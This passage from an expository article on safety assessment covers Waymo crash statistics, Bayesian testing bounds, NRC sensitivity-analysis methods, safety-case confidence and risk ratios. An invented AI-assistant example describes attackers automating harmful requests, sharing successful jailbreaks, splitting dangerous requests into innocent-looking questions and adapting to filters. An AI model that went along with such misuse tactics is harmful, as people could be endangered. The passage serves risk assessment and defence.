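| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | Too few to say |

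For crashes overall and for injuries, the whole interval lies far below 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. For pedestrians and cyclists, the interval includes both a large improvement and a rate well above that of human drivers. The zero in the last row is even less informative, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crash over this distance.

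Waymo's figures to June 2026 fill some of these gaps. Waymo reports 7 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 cyclist injury crashes instead of 65. Crashes with a serious injury or a death are 95% lower, at about 3 instead of 58. Based on those counts, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash in this category only once it has the police report, so the 3 could still rise, but it would have to rise more than tenfold before the difference disappeared.

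For deaths alone, the required distance depends on the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock counted deaths per mile nationwide, while Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile on city streets, which gives a rate about twice as high. By that second benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, and Waymo could show a clear difference only if it had no more than one.

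### Which human drivers?

The benchmark for injuries is just as sensitive to such choices. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported injuries, gives more weight to the streets its taxis use most, and draws the boundary of the area differently. But Teoh and colleagues also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes, so the two differences partly cancel. Across all cities, Waymo reports that its taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues report 81% fewer.

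US police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so it has to compare its rate with the second figure. If it used the first, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would appear to crash about 1.7 times as often.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warn that beating this average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers too, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. A study of insurance claims comes somewhat closer to that comparison by using the newest human-driven cars as a benchmark. With that benchmark, Waymo's reduction in injury claims falls only from 92% to 90%.

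Another objection is that in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the Waymo car was empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not a car is empty, and that crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle are also down by 82%. This is a good answer for injuries overall, but it does not show how much of the reduction in serious injuries comes from empty seats.

The result applies to Waymo on the roads where it drove. Nearly half its crashes in the study were on streets with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and none of its cities gets much snow. Other companies do not publish their full mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system could not support continuous monitoring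 of a large expansion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's, but the mix cannot show how often a company's cars crash.

### Using beliefs from before the test

The 95% in the 3/p rule means that a system with failure rate $p$ would pass the test only one time in twenty. To conclude that the system itself is 95% likely to be good enough, an assessor must also state how plausible each failure rate was before the test, called a prior, and combine it with the test results using Bayes' theorem. The answer can depend heavily on the prior, and few assessors could defend a precise probability for every possible failure rate.

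Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, requires much less. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate with the worst prior consistent with them. If those beliefs are sound, the true answer is no worse than the calculated one.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from the way engineers built and checked a system, that it fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. The assessor wants to claim that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Many priors fit that one belief. In the worst of them, the 90% sits exactly at one in 100,000, because any lower rate would make a clean test more likely and so strengthen the claim. The other 10% sits just above one in 10,000, where the claim is false but the test is least likely to reveal it. After $n$ uses without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

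$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-4})^n}$$

Confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 uses, compared with 30,000 under the 3/p rule. If the assessor had been only 50% sure beforehand, it would take about 33,000 uses, so the prior belief would not have reduced the number needed.

The method also shows when an assessor's initial belief is too weak for testing to strengthen. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure only that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses, which is the claim itself. The worst prior then puts 90% of the probability at that limit and 10% just above it. No amount of testing can tell these two failure rates apart, so confidence stays at 90%. Testing can raise it only if the assessor has some reason to think the system is better than the claim requires.

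An assessor who was 90% sure that a driverless fleet's death rate was at most a tenth of the human rate would need about 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. The low rate of serious injuries supports such a belief, as does a simulation that put Waymo's software in place of human drivers in reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

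But going from serious injuries to deaths assumes that driverless cars kill people in much the same circumstances as human drivers do, which is itself a small hazard model. The simulation covers only crashes that people caused, so it could not include anything like the accident in which a car from Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about black-box methods apply here too, because engineers need a basis for the 90%, and they have less of one for a learned system than for conventional software.

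### Adding what happens in operation

A laboratory test result for an AI component doesn't account for conditions on the road that nobody tested, errors that a monitor may catch, or possible mistakes in the test data. Safety cases usually discuss these factors in words alongside a numerical test result. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) combines them all in one calculation.

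One example is a component that looks for stop signs on public streets in Germany. The dangerous error is missing a sign without warning the rest of the car, and the target is to show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of this error is below 0.2% per sign. If the test is the only consideration, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. This limit is lower than 200, which is 0.2% of 100,000, because the target requires high confidence.

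With the other evidence, the limit on the probability of a dangerous error is

$$P(\text{dangerous error}) \le f\,(1 - s - d) + s\,(1 - g)$$

Here $f$ is the test's upper limit on the miss rate, $s$ the share of use outside the tested conditions, $d$ the share of misses that a monitor detects, and $g$ the share of out-of-scope use that the car detects. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails outside the tested conditions, because nobody can test representatively there. The table adds one consideration at a time and shows the highest $f$ that still meets the target.

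| Consideration added | Assumed value | Highest permitted limit from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | | 0.20% |
| Some use is outside the tested conditions | 0.05% of uses | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches some misses | 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning shows when the car has left Germany | 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
| Some test images have wrong labels | 0.1% of images | 0.15% |

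The monitor caught 85 of about 200 misses, or 42%, but with so few cases the lower bound at 99.99% confidence is only 30%. Kläs and colleagues again assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a miss. Under that assumption, mislabelling one image in a thousand worsens the result by more than the monitor improves it, so a developer might gain more from checking the labels than from improving the monitor.

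The method proposed by Kläs and colleagues makes it harder to hide weak evidence behind a good test result, but they concede that developers usually need expert judgement to estimate how often a component will operate outside the tested conditions. They also do not quantify how well advanced methods detect unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs. They recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence, without counting their benefit in the calculation. The figures are illustrative, and as of 2022 the team had not tried the method on a real application.

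### When past trials stop counting

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble future use and are independent. Suppose a company tests an AI assistant with 30,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the testers created those requests by rewording 300 basic ones, and the assistant treats every rewording alike, the test amounts to only 300 independent trials. The 3/p rule then supports a failure rate below 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 10,000.

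A fleet of cars has a similar problem because every car runs much the same software. Millions of separate journeys provide a lot of evidence about ordinary crashes, but very little about a fault that would affect all the cars on the same day.

Software updates are a further problem because a new version has no operating record of its own. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, since dividing them would leave too few for each, and argues that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is ready for release. The number of miles needed to assess a new version depends on the severity of the harm. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, and two or three million would normally be enough to show that a new version had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For serious injuries, the 3/p rule requires about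 14 million miles without one. For deaths, it requires at least half of all the miles Waymo has ever driven, and the company will have changed the software many times before it drives that far.

A developer can carry old evidence over to a new version if there is good reason to think it is no worse. That reason has to come from the engineering, because the old record contains no information about any fault the update introduced.

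Deliberate misuse breaks the assumptions altogether because attackers, unlike drivers, look for the rare cases in which a system fails. If an assistant fails on one random harmful request in 10,000, an attacker who automates 30,000 such requests has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same calculation the tester used. The attacker can then repeat the successful request and share it with others, so the relevant failure rate is close to 100% until the developer notices and blocks the request.

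Red-teaming provides better evidence than testing with random requests, because the testers search for weaknesses as attackers do. But the result depends on the testers' skill, time and tools, and no sample size makes up for an attack that none of them thought of.

### Where a developer still needs the hazard model

A developer can show that a system meets a target without a hazard model if the target limits something that testers can count often enough, such as missed stop signs or injury crashes per mile. But the choice of target may still depend on a hazard model. Kläs and colleagues expect engineers to derive a target such as a 0.2% chance of missing a stop sign from a fault tree for the whole vehicle. If that tree omits a way for a crash to happen, the component that recognizes stop signs can pass its test while the car remains too dangerous.

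The company in the assistant example is in a weaker position because its target is measured in deaths. Suppose its testers make 1,000 attempts to misuse the assistant and 20 succeed (these figures are also invented). The 95% interval for the share of attempts that get past the safeguards is about 1.2% to 3.1%. A true share of 20% would put the assistant over its target. Sampling error could not explain a gap that large, but attackers who are better than the testers could succeed that often.

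The test provides no information about the other three inputs. Operating records could in principle replace two of them, the number of attempts and the share of successful attempts that lead to harm. If each harmful event kills five people, the target of 0.3 deaths a year allows 0.06 events a year, and by the 3/p rule the company would need 50 years without a harmful event. It would also have to be sure of noticing any such event, and the assistant and its users would have to stay the same throughout. The figure of five deaths per event would still come from the hazard model.

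## What does sensitivity analysis show, and what does it miss?

Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs or form of a hazard model to see how much its conclusion changes. The company in the assistant example needs it because tests and operating records can't replace most of its model's inputs. The analysis shows which errors would push the estimate over the target and which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty. But it covers only the errors that someone thinks to try, so an estimate can stay below the target in every variation and still leave out the pathway that causes the harm.

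Operators of US nuclear power stations do sensitivity analysis when they ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve a change to a plant. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the industry's name for a full hazard model. A PRA usually estimates the yearly frequency of damage to the reactor core, which the operator compares with a limit much like a risk target. According to NRC training material, the decision-maker needs to know how much the uncertainties affect the result, whether they could push it past the limit, and whether anyone can find and reduce the main source of uncertainty.

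### One input at a time

The simplest method is to vary one input across its range and keep the others at their best guesses. The earlier simulation of the assistant example gave every input the same range, a factor of three either way. A more careful company would give wider ranges to the inputs it knows less about. The 90% ranges below are invented, like all the figures in the example.

| Input | Best guess | 90% range | Estimated deaths a year across that range |
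|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts a year | 100 | 33 to 300 (factor of 3) | 0.033 to 0.3 |
| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 2% | 0.4% to 10% (factor of 5) | 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Share of successful attempts that lead to harm | 1% | 0.1% to 10% (factor of 10) | 0.01 to 1 |
| Deaths in each harmful event | 5 | 1.25 to 20 (factor of 4) | 0.025 to 0.4 |

The last column is easy to calculate because the hazard model is a product. If $R_0$ is the estimate using the best guess for every input, and input $i$ could be wrong by a factor of $k_i$ either way, the estimate ranges from $R_0/k_i$ to $R_0 k_i$.

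Analysts often draw these ranges as a "tornado chart", a set of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. Here the longest bar is for the share of successful attempts that lead to harm. Three of the four bars cross the target of 0.3 deaths a year, and the fourth just reaches it.

The chart doesn't show what happens when two inputs are wrong together. The estimate is 0.2 deaths if there are 200 attempts a year instead of 100, or if 4% of attempts get through instead of 2%. If both happen, the estimate is 0.4, which is over the target.

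The problem is worse where one part backs up another. For the two amplifiers in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, the chance that both fail independently is one in a million. If an analyst assumes that either one is certain to fail, the chance that both fail rises to 1 in 1,000. But if an assumption behind both estimates is wrong and both amplifiers are certain to fail, the system is certain to fail too, and neither bar on the chart goes above 1 in 1,000. Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to change all the events that depend on the same assumption at once and recalculate, because adding up the separate results does not give the joint one.

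### Which input contributes most to the uncertainty?

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, let all the inputs vary at once. If $Y$ is the result and $X_i$ one of the inputs, the first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

To calculate the index, the analyst fixes $X_i$ at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for every possible value of $X_i$. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of the result. An index of 0.5 means that learning the input's exact value would, on average, remove half the variance.

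A second index adds the effects that an input has only in combination with others. Here $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $X_i$:

$$S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_{\sim i}]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

For a product of independent inputs, it is convenient to take logarithms, because the logarithm of the risk is the sum of the logarithms of the inputs and their variances add up. Suppose each input follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its standard deviation on that scale is $\sigma_i = \ln k_i / 1.645$, since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. Both indices then reduce to

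$$S_i = \frac{(\ln k_i)^2}{\sum_j (\ln k_j)^2}$$

The squared natural logarithms of the factors 3, 5, 10 and 4 are 1.21, 2.59, 5.30 and 1.92, which add up to 11.02. The number of attempts therefore accounts for about 11% of the variance, the share that gets past the safeguards for 24%, the share that leads to harm for 48%, and the deaths per event for 17%. The square root of 11.02 is 3.32, and $e^{3.32}$ is about 28, so 90% of the results lie within a factor of 28 of the best guess, between 0.0036 and 2.8 deaths a year.

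If the company learned exactly what share leads to harm, that factor would fall from 28 to 11. But that share is one of the inputs the company is least able to observe. More red-teaming would reduce only the 24%, and only to the extent that the testers resemble real attackers. Value-of-information analysis can help determine whether a piece of research is worth its cost.

The percentages apply to the logarithm of the risk. For deaths themselves, the share that leads to harm has a first-order index of 11% and a total index of 87%, because a high value adds the most deaths when the other inputs are also high. The four inputs rank in the same order on each measure, but anyone who reports "48% of the uncertainty" in a safety case should say which measure they used.

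In SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues avoid this choice by using Borgonovo's delta, which measures how far the whole distribution of the result shifts when the analyst fixes one input. Delta has the same value for damage and for the logarithm of damage. Their finding that all four factors contribute about equally to the spread is based on this measure.

They also estimated how much each factor contributes to the change in damage from AI, again on a logarithmic scale. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, the number of attackers would account for a third of the increase and the chance of success for two thirds. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. A finer ranking, by stage of attack, depends partly on the stage at which analysts record an effect. In some scenarios, the team sets the chance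 of success at reconnaissance (studying the target) to 100%, because an attacker can hardly fail at it. AI may still improve the reconnaissance, but the model can then include that benefit only by raising the chance of success at a later stage.

### Median or mean?

The company's best guesses give 0.1 deaths a year. This is the median, meaning that the true figure is as likely to be above it as below it. The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher:

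$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2} = 0.1 \times e^{4.07/2} \approx 0.77$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the logarithm of the risk, 11.02 divided by the square of 1.645. The assistant's median risk meets the target of 0.3, but its expected risk is about 2.6 times the target, even though seven out of ten simulated results are below it. Nearly two thirds of the expected deaths come from the worst 5% of results.

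The company has to use the mean rather than the lower figure, because its target limits expected deaths. The NRC also compares means with its limits. Drouin and colleagues report that in typical nuclear analyses the mean lies at about the 70th to 80th percentile of the distribution. In the assistant example it lies at the 84th, because the ranges are so wide.

A mean that depends so heavily on extreme results also depends on the exact shape of the distribution. A lognormal distribution allows the share of attempts to exceed 100%, which is impossible. In this example such values contribute only about 3% of the mean, but they would contribute more with wider ranges.

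The calculation also assumes that the four errors are independent. Drouin and colleagues give an example with two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if neither opens. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000, and multiplying the two means gives a system failure probability of 2.3 in a million. But the analyst estimated both probabilities from the same records of similar valves, so any error in the records affects both estimates in the same direction. Using a single uncertain value for both valves raises the system's mean failure probability to 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high.

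This correlation concerns what the analyst knows, and it exists even if one valve's failure has no effect on the other. The hazard model has to include this correlation and, separately, any common causes that make both valves physically fail. A simulation accounts for the correlation by drawing one value from the shared distribution and using it for every part that depends on the same data.

The company might have a similar problem with its first two inputs. If it underestimates how many serious attackers there are, it probably underestimates both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. With full correlation, the two standard deviations add up before squaring:

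$$\sigma^2 = (\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \sigma_4^2 \approx 5.38$$

The mean rises from 0.77 to about 1.5 deaths a year, and the 90% range widens from a factor of 28 to a factor of 45. The median stays at 0.1 and the tornado chart looks the same, so a company that reported only the median and the chart would miss the change.

### How wrong would an input have to be?

Ranges are hard to defend because someone has to choose them. Break-even analysis instead calculates how wrong an input must be to reverse the decision. If the hazard model multiplies its inputs, this factor is the target divided by the estimate. At the company's best guesses it is $0.3/0.1 = 3$, so the claim fails if the true value of any one input is more than three times the company's guess. It also fails if the true values of all four inputs are 32% above the guesses.

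On expectation, the claim has already failed. Suppose the company adds a filter that cuts the share of attempts that get past the safeguards tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, and the ranges stay as wide as before. The mean falls to about 0.077 deaths a year, which leaves a margin of

$$\frac{0.3}{0.077} \approx 3.9$$

The company can apply the same test to the filter. A tenfold cut means the filter stops 90% of the attempts that now get through. It needs to stop only about 61% of them to bring the mean down to 0.3, or about 80% if the first two inputs are fully correlated. A critic who expects the filter to stop 85% rather than 90% can therefore still accept the conclusion.

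Nuclear analysts begin with an even cruder test, in which they assume that an uncertain event is certain to happen. If the total risk still stays within the limit, the event's true probability can't change the decision. In Drouin and colleagues' example, the calculated frequency of core damage is 3 in 100,000 a year and the limit is 5 in 100,000. Analysts can therefore ignore the uncertainty about any event that multiplies the total by less than about 1.7 when they assume it is certain. For other events, they find the "transitional" probability at which the total reaches the limit, then ask whether any credible evidence supports a value that high.

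The crude test is little help to the company. The estimate would rise 50-fold if every attempt got past the original safeguards, and 100-fold if every success led to harm. The number of attempts and the deaths per event have no upper limit to test. The company therefore has to argue for which values are credible for all four inputs.

Analysts often multiply inputs by 2, 5 or 10 to see how the result changes. Drouin and colleagues accept this only if the analyst can justify the factor from an understanding of what causes the uncertainty. If nobody can justify a factor, the operator may assume one, show that the risk is still acceptable, and then monitor the plant to confirm that the real change is no larger. This works only for things the operator can count often enough. An AI developer might be able to check an assumed rise in misuse attempts, but would have more trouble checking the share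 of successful attempts that end in harm.

How much justification the NRC asks for depends on the margin. If the mean is about a tenth of the limit or less, a qualitative argument that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision is generally enough. Closer to the limit, the staff examine the analysis more strictly and may look for extra safeguards or monitoring. By that standard, the company would still need a full treatment of its uncertainties, because the assistant's margin is 3.9.

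### Changing the form of the hazard model

None of these calculations changes the form of the hazard model. To test the form, the analyst has to build an alternative model and run it. At a nuclear plant, for example, experts may disagree about whether a cooling system needs one working pump or two. The answer changes a gate in the fault tree, and adjusting the pumps' failure rates doesn't have the same effect. Drouin and colleagues tell operators to recalculate the risk for each credible alternative, meaning one with a sound technical basis. If any alternative brings the result up to the limit, the operator has to address that assumption openly in the application.

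Some assumptions need to be tested together. After a plant loses power from the grid, the crew can try to restore the grid connection or restart a failed diesel generator. Many generators need battery power to start, and how long the batteries last depends on how quickly the crew switches off equipment it doesn't need. An analyst who was too optimistic about the crew could be wrong about both the batteries and the generators, and the joint effect may be greater than the sum of the separate effects.

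Nuclear operators don't have to compare alternative models when they use a "consensus model". Such a model must have a published basis, peer review and wide adoption, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must have used or accepted it for the kind of application in question. If two supposed consensus models give clearly different results, neither qualifies. AI developers have no comparable model for misuse, so they have to compare alternatives.

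For the assistant example, the company might compare these four (the figures are invented, and all inputs are at their best guesses, without the new filter):

| Form of the hazard model | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 |
| Users share each successful method, which works nine more times before the company blocks it | 1 |
| One harmful event in 100 kills 5,000 people instead of five | 1.1 |
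| Users split dangerous requests into innocent-looking questions, as in the earlier example | 5 |

All three alternatives exceed the target. The third row also shows how much the company's 90% range for deaths per event can hide. Under the lognormal curve, an event with 5,000 deaths is practically impossible, even though the range, from 1.25 to 20, looks generous.

Analysts can also give each form a probability and take a weighted average, as in the earlier calculation with a 10% chance of a missing pathway. Drouin and colleagues describe this as unusual, although some studies of reactor accidents and earthquake hazards have done it. Instead of guessing the probability, the company can calculate its break-even point. Suppose the new filter doesn't recognise split requests, and there is a probability $w$ that such requests cause five deaths a year. The assistant meets its target only if

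$$0.077\,(1-w) + 5w \le 0.3$$

which requires $w$ to be below about 4.5%.

### Confidence in the argument

Engineers can vary the argument of a safety case as well as its hazard model. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (2025), Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna assign a level of confidence to each claim and piece of evidence, calculate the confidence in the top claim, and look for the points where a small doubt would lower that confidence most. They were prompted by a real case in which engineers issued a safety case and then found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that used it. Safety arguments are usually drawn as trees, which don't show when evidence on separate branches depends on the same equipment.

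If several pieces of evidence each support a claim on their own, the confidence in the claim is

$$P = 1 - (1-k)\prod_i (1 - x_i v_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the confidence in a piece of evidence, $v_i$ is how strongly it would support the claim if it were right, and $k$ is the confidence that the claim would have without any of it. If a claim needs all its subclaims, the formula becomes

$$P = (1-k)\prod_i \big(1 - (1-x_i)v_i\big)$$

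and $k$ is the doubt that would remain even if every subclaim were certain.

In one example, engineers want to show that an algorithm is correct. They are 90% confident in their test results, but the tests give only 17% support to the claim, because no finite number of tests covers every case. They also have a mathematical proof that would establish the claim if correct, but nobody has checked it and they are only 50% confident in it. With $k = 0$, the first formula gives 58% confidence in the claim. Raising confidence in the tests to 100% would add about one percentage point, while raising confidence in the proof to 90% would bring the total to 92%, so the engineers should check the proof.

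The larger example is an invented but realistic safety case for a system that helps drive a train. It has 105 nodes, 42 of them pieces of evidence, and Hobbs and colleagues recorded who wrote and who approved each piece, when, and with what equipment. A program flagged that one person had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. When the program lowered the confidence in everything she had approved, confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%.

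This finding is useful because it gives the company a reason to have someone else check those reports. The number itself is much less meaningful, because it depends on how far the program lowers confidence in each report, which is a choice. It doesn't mean that the train is 68% more likely to crash. Hobbs and colleagues know that such calculations can turn rough guesses into falsely precise results, so they treat the confidence levels as starting points and rely on ratios between them.

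Using ratios only partly protects the analysis from wrong guesses. Under the second formula, doubting one subclaim lowers the total by the same proportion whatever the confidence in the others, but under the first, the proportion depends on that confidence. If the proof in the algorithm example turns out to be worthless, confidence falls from 58% to 15%, a drop of 73%. But if the engineers had judged that the tests give 50% support instead of 17%, the same discovery would lower confidence from 73% to 45%, a drop of only 38%, and the proof would seem about half as important.

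A calculated confidence of 58% can't be checked against outcomes, because nobody has recorded how many safety cases turned out to be wrong across a large set with the same confidence. A developer should therefore not use such a figure as the probability that an argument is sound in the earlier formula for overall accident risk. That formula needs an absolute probability, which Hobbs and colleagues don't claim to provide.

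### Errors that no variation reveals

The variance shares in the assistant example add up to 100%, but only of the uncertainty in the original hazard model. Split requests contributed nothing until the company added them as a separate form. Murray and colleagues describe an extreme case in which amateur hackers do not currently attack the control systems of uranium processing plants. The baseline number of attackers is then zero, and multiplying it by 2, 5 or 10 still gives zero. To include the risk that AI might make such attacks possible, an analyst has to invent a figure without a baseline.

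Ranges can also be too narrow. If the company's 90% ranges contain the true values only 80% of the time, the mean rises from 0.77 to about 2.9 deaths a year. The variance shares would not show this, because they stay the same when every range widens in proportion. The tornado chart would have longer bars but the same shape.

Finally, all the variants may share an assumption. All nine of SaferAI's hazard models leave out how defenders react to new attacks, so comparing them can't show how much that omission matters. A shared assumption can mislead even when it is cautious. If a company greatly overstates the harm from one pathway, a second will look unimportant by comparison, and the company may neglect it.

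Drouin and colleagues accept that no analysis can deal with failures nobody knows about. For those, the NRC relies on several layers of protection, safety margins and monitoring. Known omissions are easier to handle, because the operator can either show that even the worst credible outcome would add very little risk or narrow the change it is requesting. For example, a plant without a hazard model for fires can limit a proposed change to equipment that plays no part in dealing with them. Similarly, a developer could exclude a use of its AI system that its hazard model doesn't cover, if it can enforce the restriction.

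### Partial remedies

Hazard models from independent teams, like the seven that analysed the ammonia plant, are less likely to share a mistake than variants from one team, but their data must be independent too. If two teams both take the number of attempts from the company's own monitoring, both will miss any attempts the monitoring misses.

Incident data can quickly rule out the worst possibilities. In the assistant example, most of the expected deaths come from cases in which harmful events are far more frequent than the company thinks, and in those cases a harmful event would probably happen soon. With the original safeguards and independent inputs, five years without a harmful event would lower the mean from 0.77 to about 0.23 deaths a year, by Bayes' theorem. This is much shorter than the 50 years that the company would need without the hazard model, but the result depends on the same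 conditions and on the company's ranges being right. Five years without a harmful event also provide almost no evidence about an event that kills 5,000 people once in several thousand years.

Developers of new systems have no such record at first, and neither do designers of new reactors, who cannot walk through the plant, interview its staff or use its failure data. Drouin and colleagues tell these designers to write down every assumption they make in place of missing information, explain its basis, and check it when the information becomes available. Until then, the designers should expect the regulator to hold them to those assumptions.

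The last remedy is to search deliberately for counter-arguments. Drouin and colleagues make the search systematic by having analysts go through each step in the construction of the hazard model, identify their assumptions, and record which part of the result each one affects and whether it errs on the side of caution. People who did not build the hazard model should search too, and they can use break-even analysis to work out how large an omission would overturn the claim. With the new filter in place, the company estimates 0.077 deaths a year against a target of 0.3, so a single credible pathway missing from the hazard model would overturn the claim if it added more than about 0.22 expected deaths a year.

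## Which comparisons hold when the absolute numbers do not?

A hazard model's risk estimates for two options can be badly wrong and still show correctly which is safer, as long as the errors affect both options alike. Aviation engineers rely on this when they compare collision-avoidance systems, and the NRC relied on it in 1979 after losing confidence in its best-known estimate of reactor risk. AI developers also make comparisons, usually by asking how much risk a new system adds to what already exists. These comparisons are weaker because fewer of the errors cancel and the existing risk can grow with each release.

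### When errors cancel

Suppose a hazard model gives estimates $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ for the risks of two options, and the true risks are $c_A$ and $c_B$ times those estimates. The true ratio is

$$\frac{R_A}{R_B} = \frac{c_A}{c_B} \times \frac{\hat R_A}{\hat R_B}$$

If the hazard model misestimates both risks by the same factor ($c_A = c_B$), the estimated ratio is exactly right, even if both estimates are a thousand times too low. The ranking can be right even when the errors are unequal. If A's estimated risk is ten times B's, A is more dangerous unless the model overstates A's risk relative to B's by a factor of ten or more.

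In the assistant example, let A be the assistant with its original safeguards and B the assistant with the new filter, which stops 90% of the attempts that would otherwise get through. The company's mean estimates are 0.77 deaths a year for A and 0.077 for B (all figures in the example are invented). The company may be wrong by a factor of three about the number of attempts and by a factor of ten about the share of successful attempts that lead to harm. But if these quantities are the same for A and B, they cancel out of the ratio between the two risks, and the filter cuts the risk tenfold whatever their true values. The company then has to defend only the 90% figure, which its testers can measure for the kinds of attack they know.

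You can't tell from the ratio alone whether the assistant meets its target of 0.3. If the original risk is 7.7 deaths a year, a tenfold cut leaves 0.77, which is above the target. The filter would also prevent 6.9 deaths a year instead of 0.69, so a developer deciding whether a safeguard is worth using still needs a rough absolute figure.

### How the assistant's tenfold cut shrinks

Suppose a pathway missing from the hazard model causes 0.2 deaths a year, and the filter has no effect on it. The true reduction is then

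$$\frac{0.77 + 0.2}{0.077 + 0.2} \approx \frac{0.97}{0.28} \approx 3.5$$

Even a perfect filter would cut the risk only 4.9-fold, because the 0.2 from the missing pathway would remain. The number of deaths prevented is still 0.69 a year, since that pathway adds the same amount to both options. The ratio of two risks stays correct if an error multiplies both by the same factor, but if the error adds the same amount to both, only their difference does. A misuse hazard model probably has both kinds of error.

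A pathway missing from the hazard model can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that instead of using the filter, the company checked users' identities, which would halve all misuse, including misuse through the missing pathway. Under the original hazard model, the filter is better, leaving 0.077 deaths a year against 0.385 with identity checks. It remains better as long as the missing pathway causes fewer than about 0.62 deaths a year. If that pathway causes five deaths a year, as split requests did in an earlier variant, the filter leaves 5.1 deaths a year and identity checks leave 2.9.

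Attackers may adapt to the safeguard. Without the filter, 100 attempts a year lead to two successes. With it, 100 attempts lead to 0.2, but if frustrated users try five times as often, the number rises to one and the filter has only halved the risk. The filter may also stop mostly clumsy attempts. If skilled users cause nearly all the harm and the filter stops half of their attempts, deaths fall by only about half even though successful attempts fall by 90%. In both cases, the filter changes a quantity that the company had cancelled out of the comparison.

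One fault can disable several safeguards. Suppose the company adds account monitoring that also cuts the risk tenfold, and claims that the two safeguards together cut it a hundredfold. If a faulty software update switches both off for one week a year, the cut is only about 34-fold, and two thirds of the remaining risk falls in that week. The cut would be even smaller if attackers noticed the fault.

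Comparisons are least reliable when the options differ mainly in rare events. In the earlier variant where one harmful event in 100 kills 5,000 people, the best guess is 1.1 deaths a year, 1.0 of them from these large events. A filter that stops nine out of ten ordinary events but none of the large ones lowers expected deaths by about 8%. The large events happen once in 5,000 years, so the company could see ordinary incidents fall by 90% and never learn that it had barely reduced the total risk.

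### Risk ratios for collision-avoidance systems

TCAS II is a system on airliners that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The FAA sponsored a family of successors called ACAS X. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives equivalent vertical instructions so that pilots need little retraining, but its designers wanted fewer nuisance alerts and a lower risk of collision. Engineers compare such systems by their risk ratio:

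$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

They estimate both probabilities by simulating many encounters between aircraft. The encounter rate cancels out, so the ratio is the same in quiet and busy airspace if the mix of encounters is the same.

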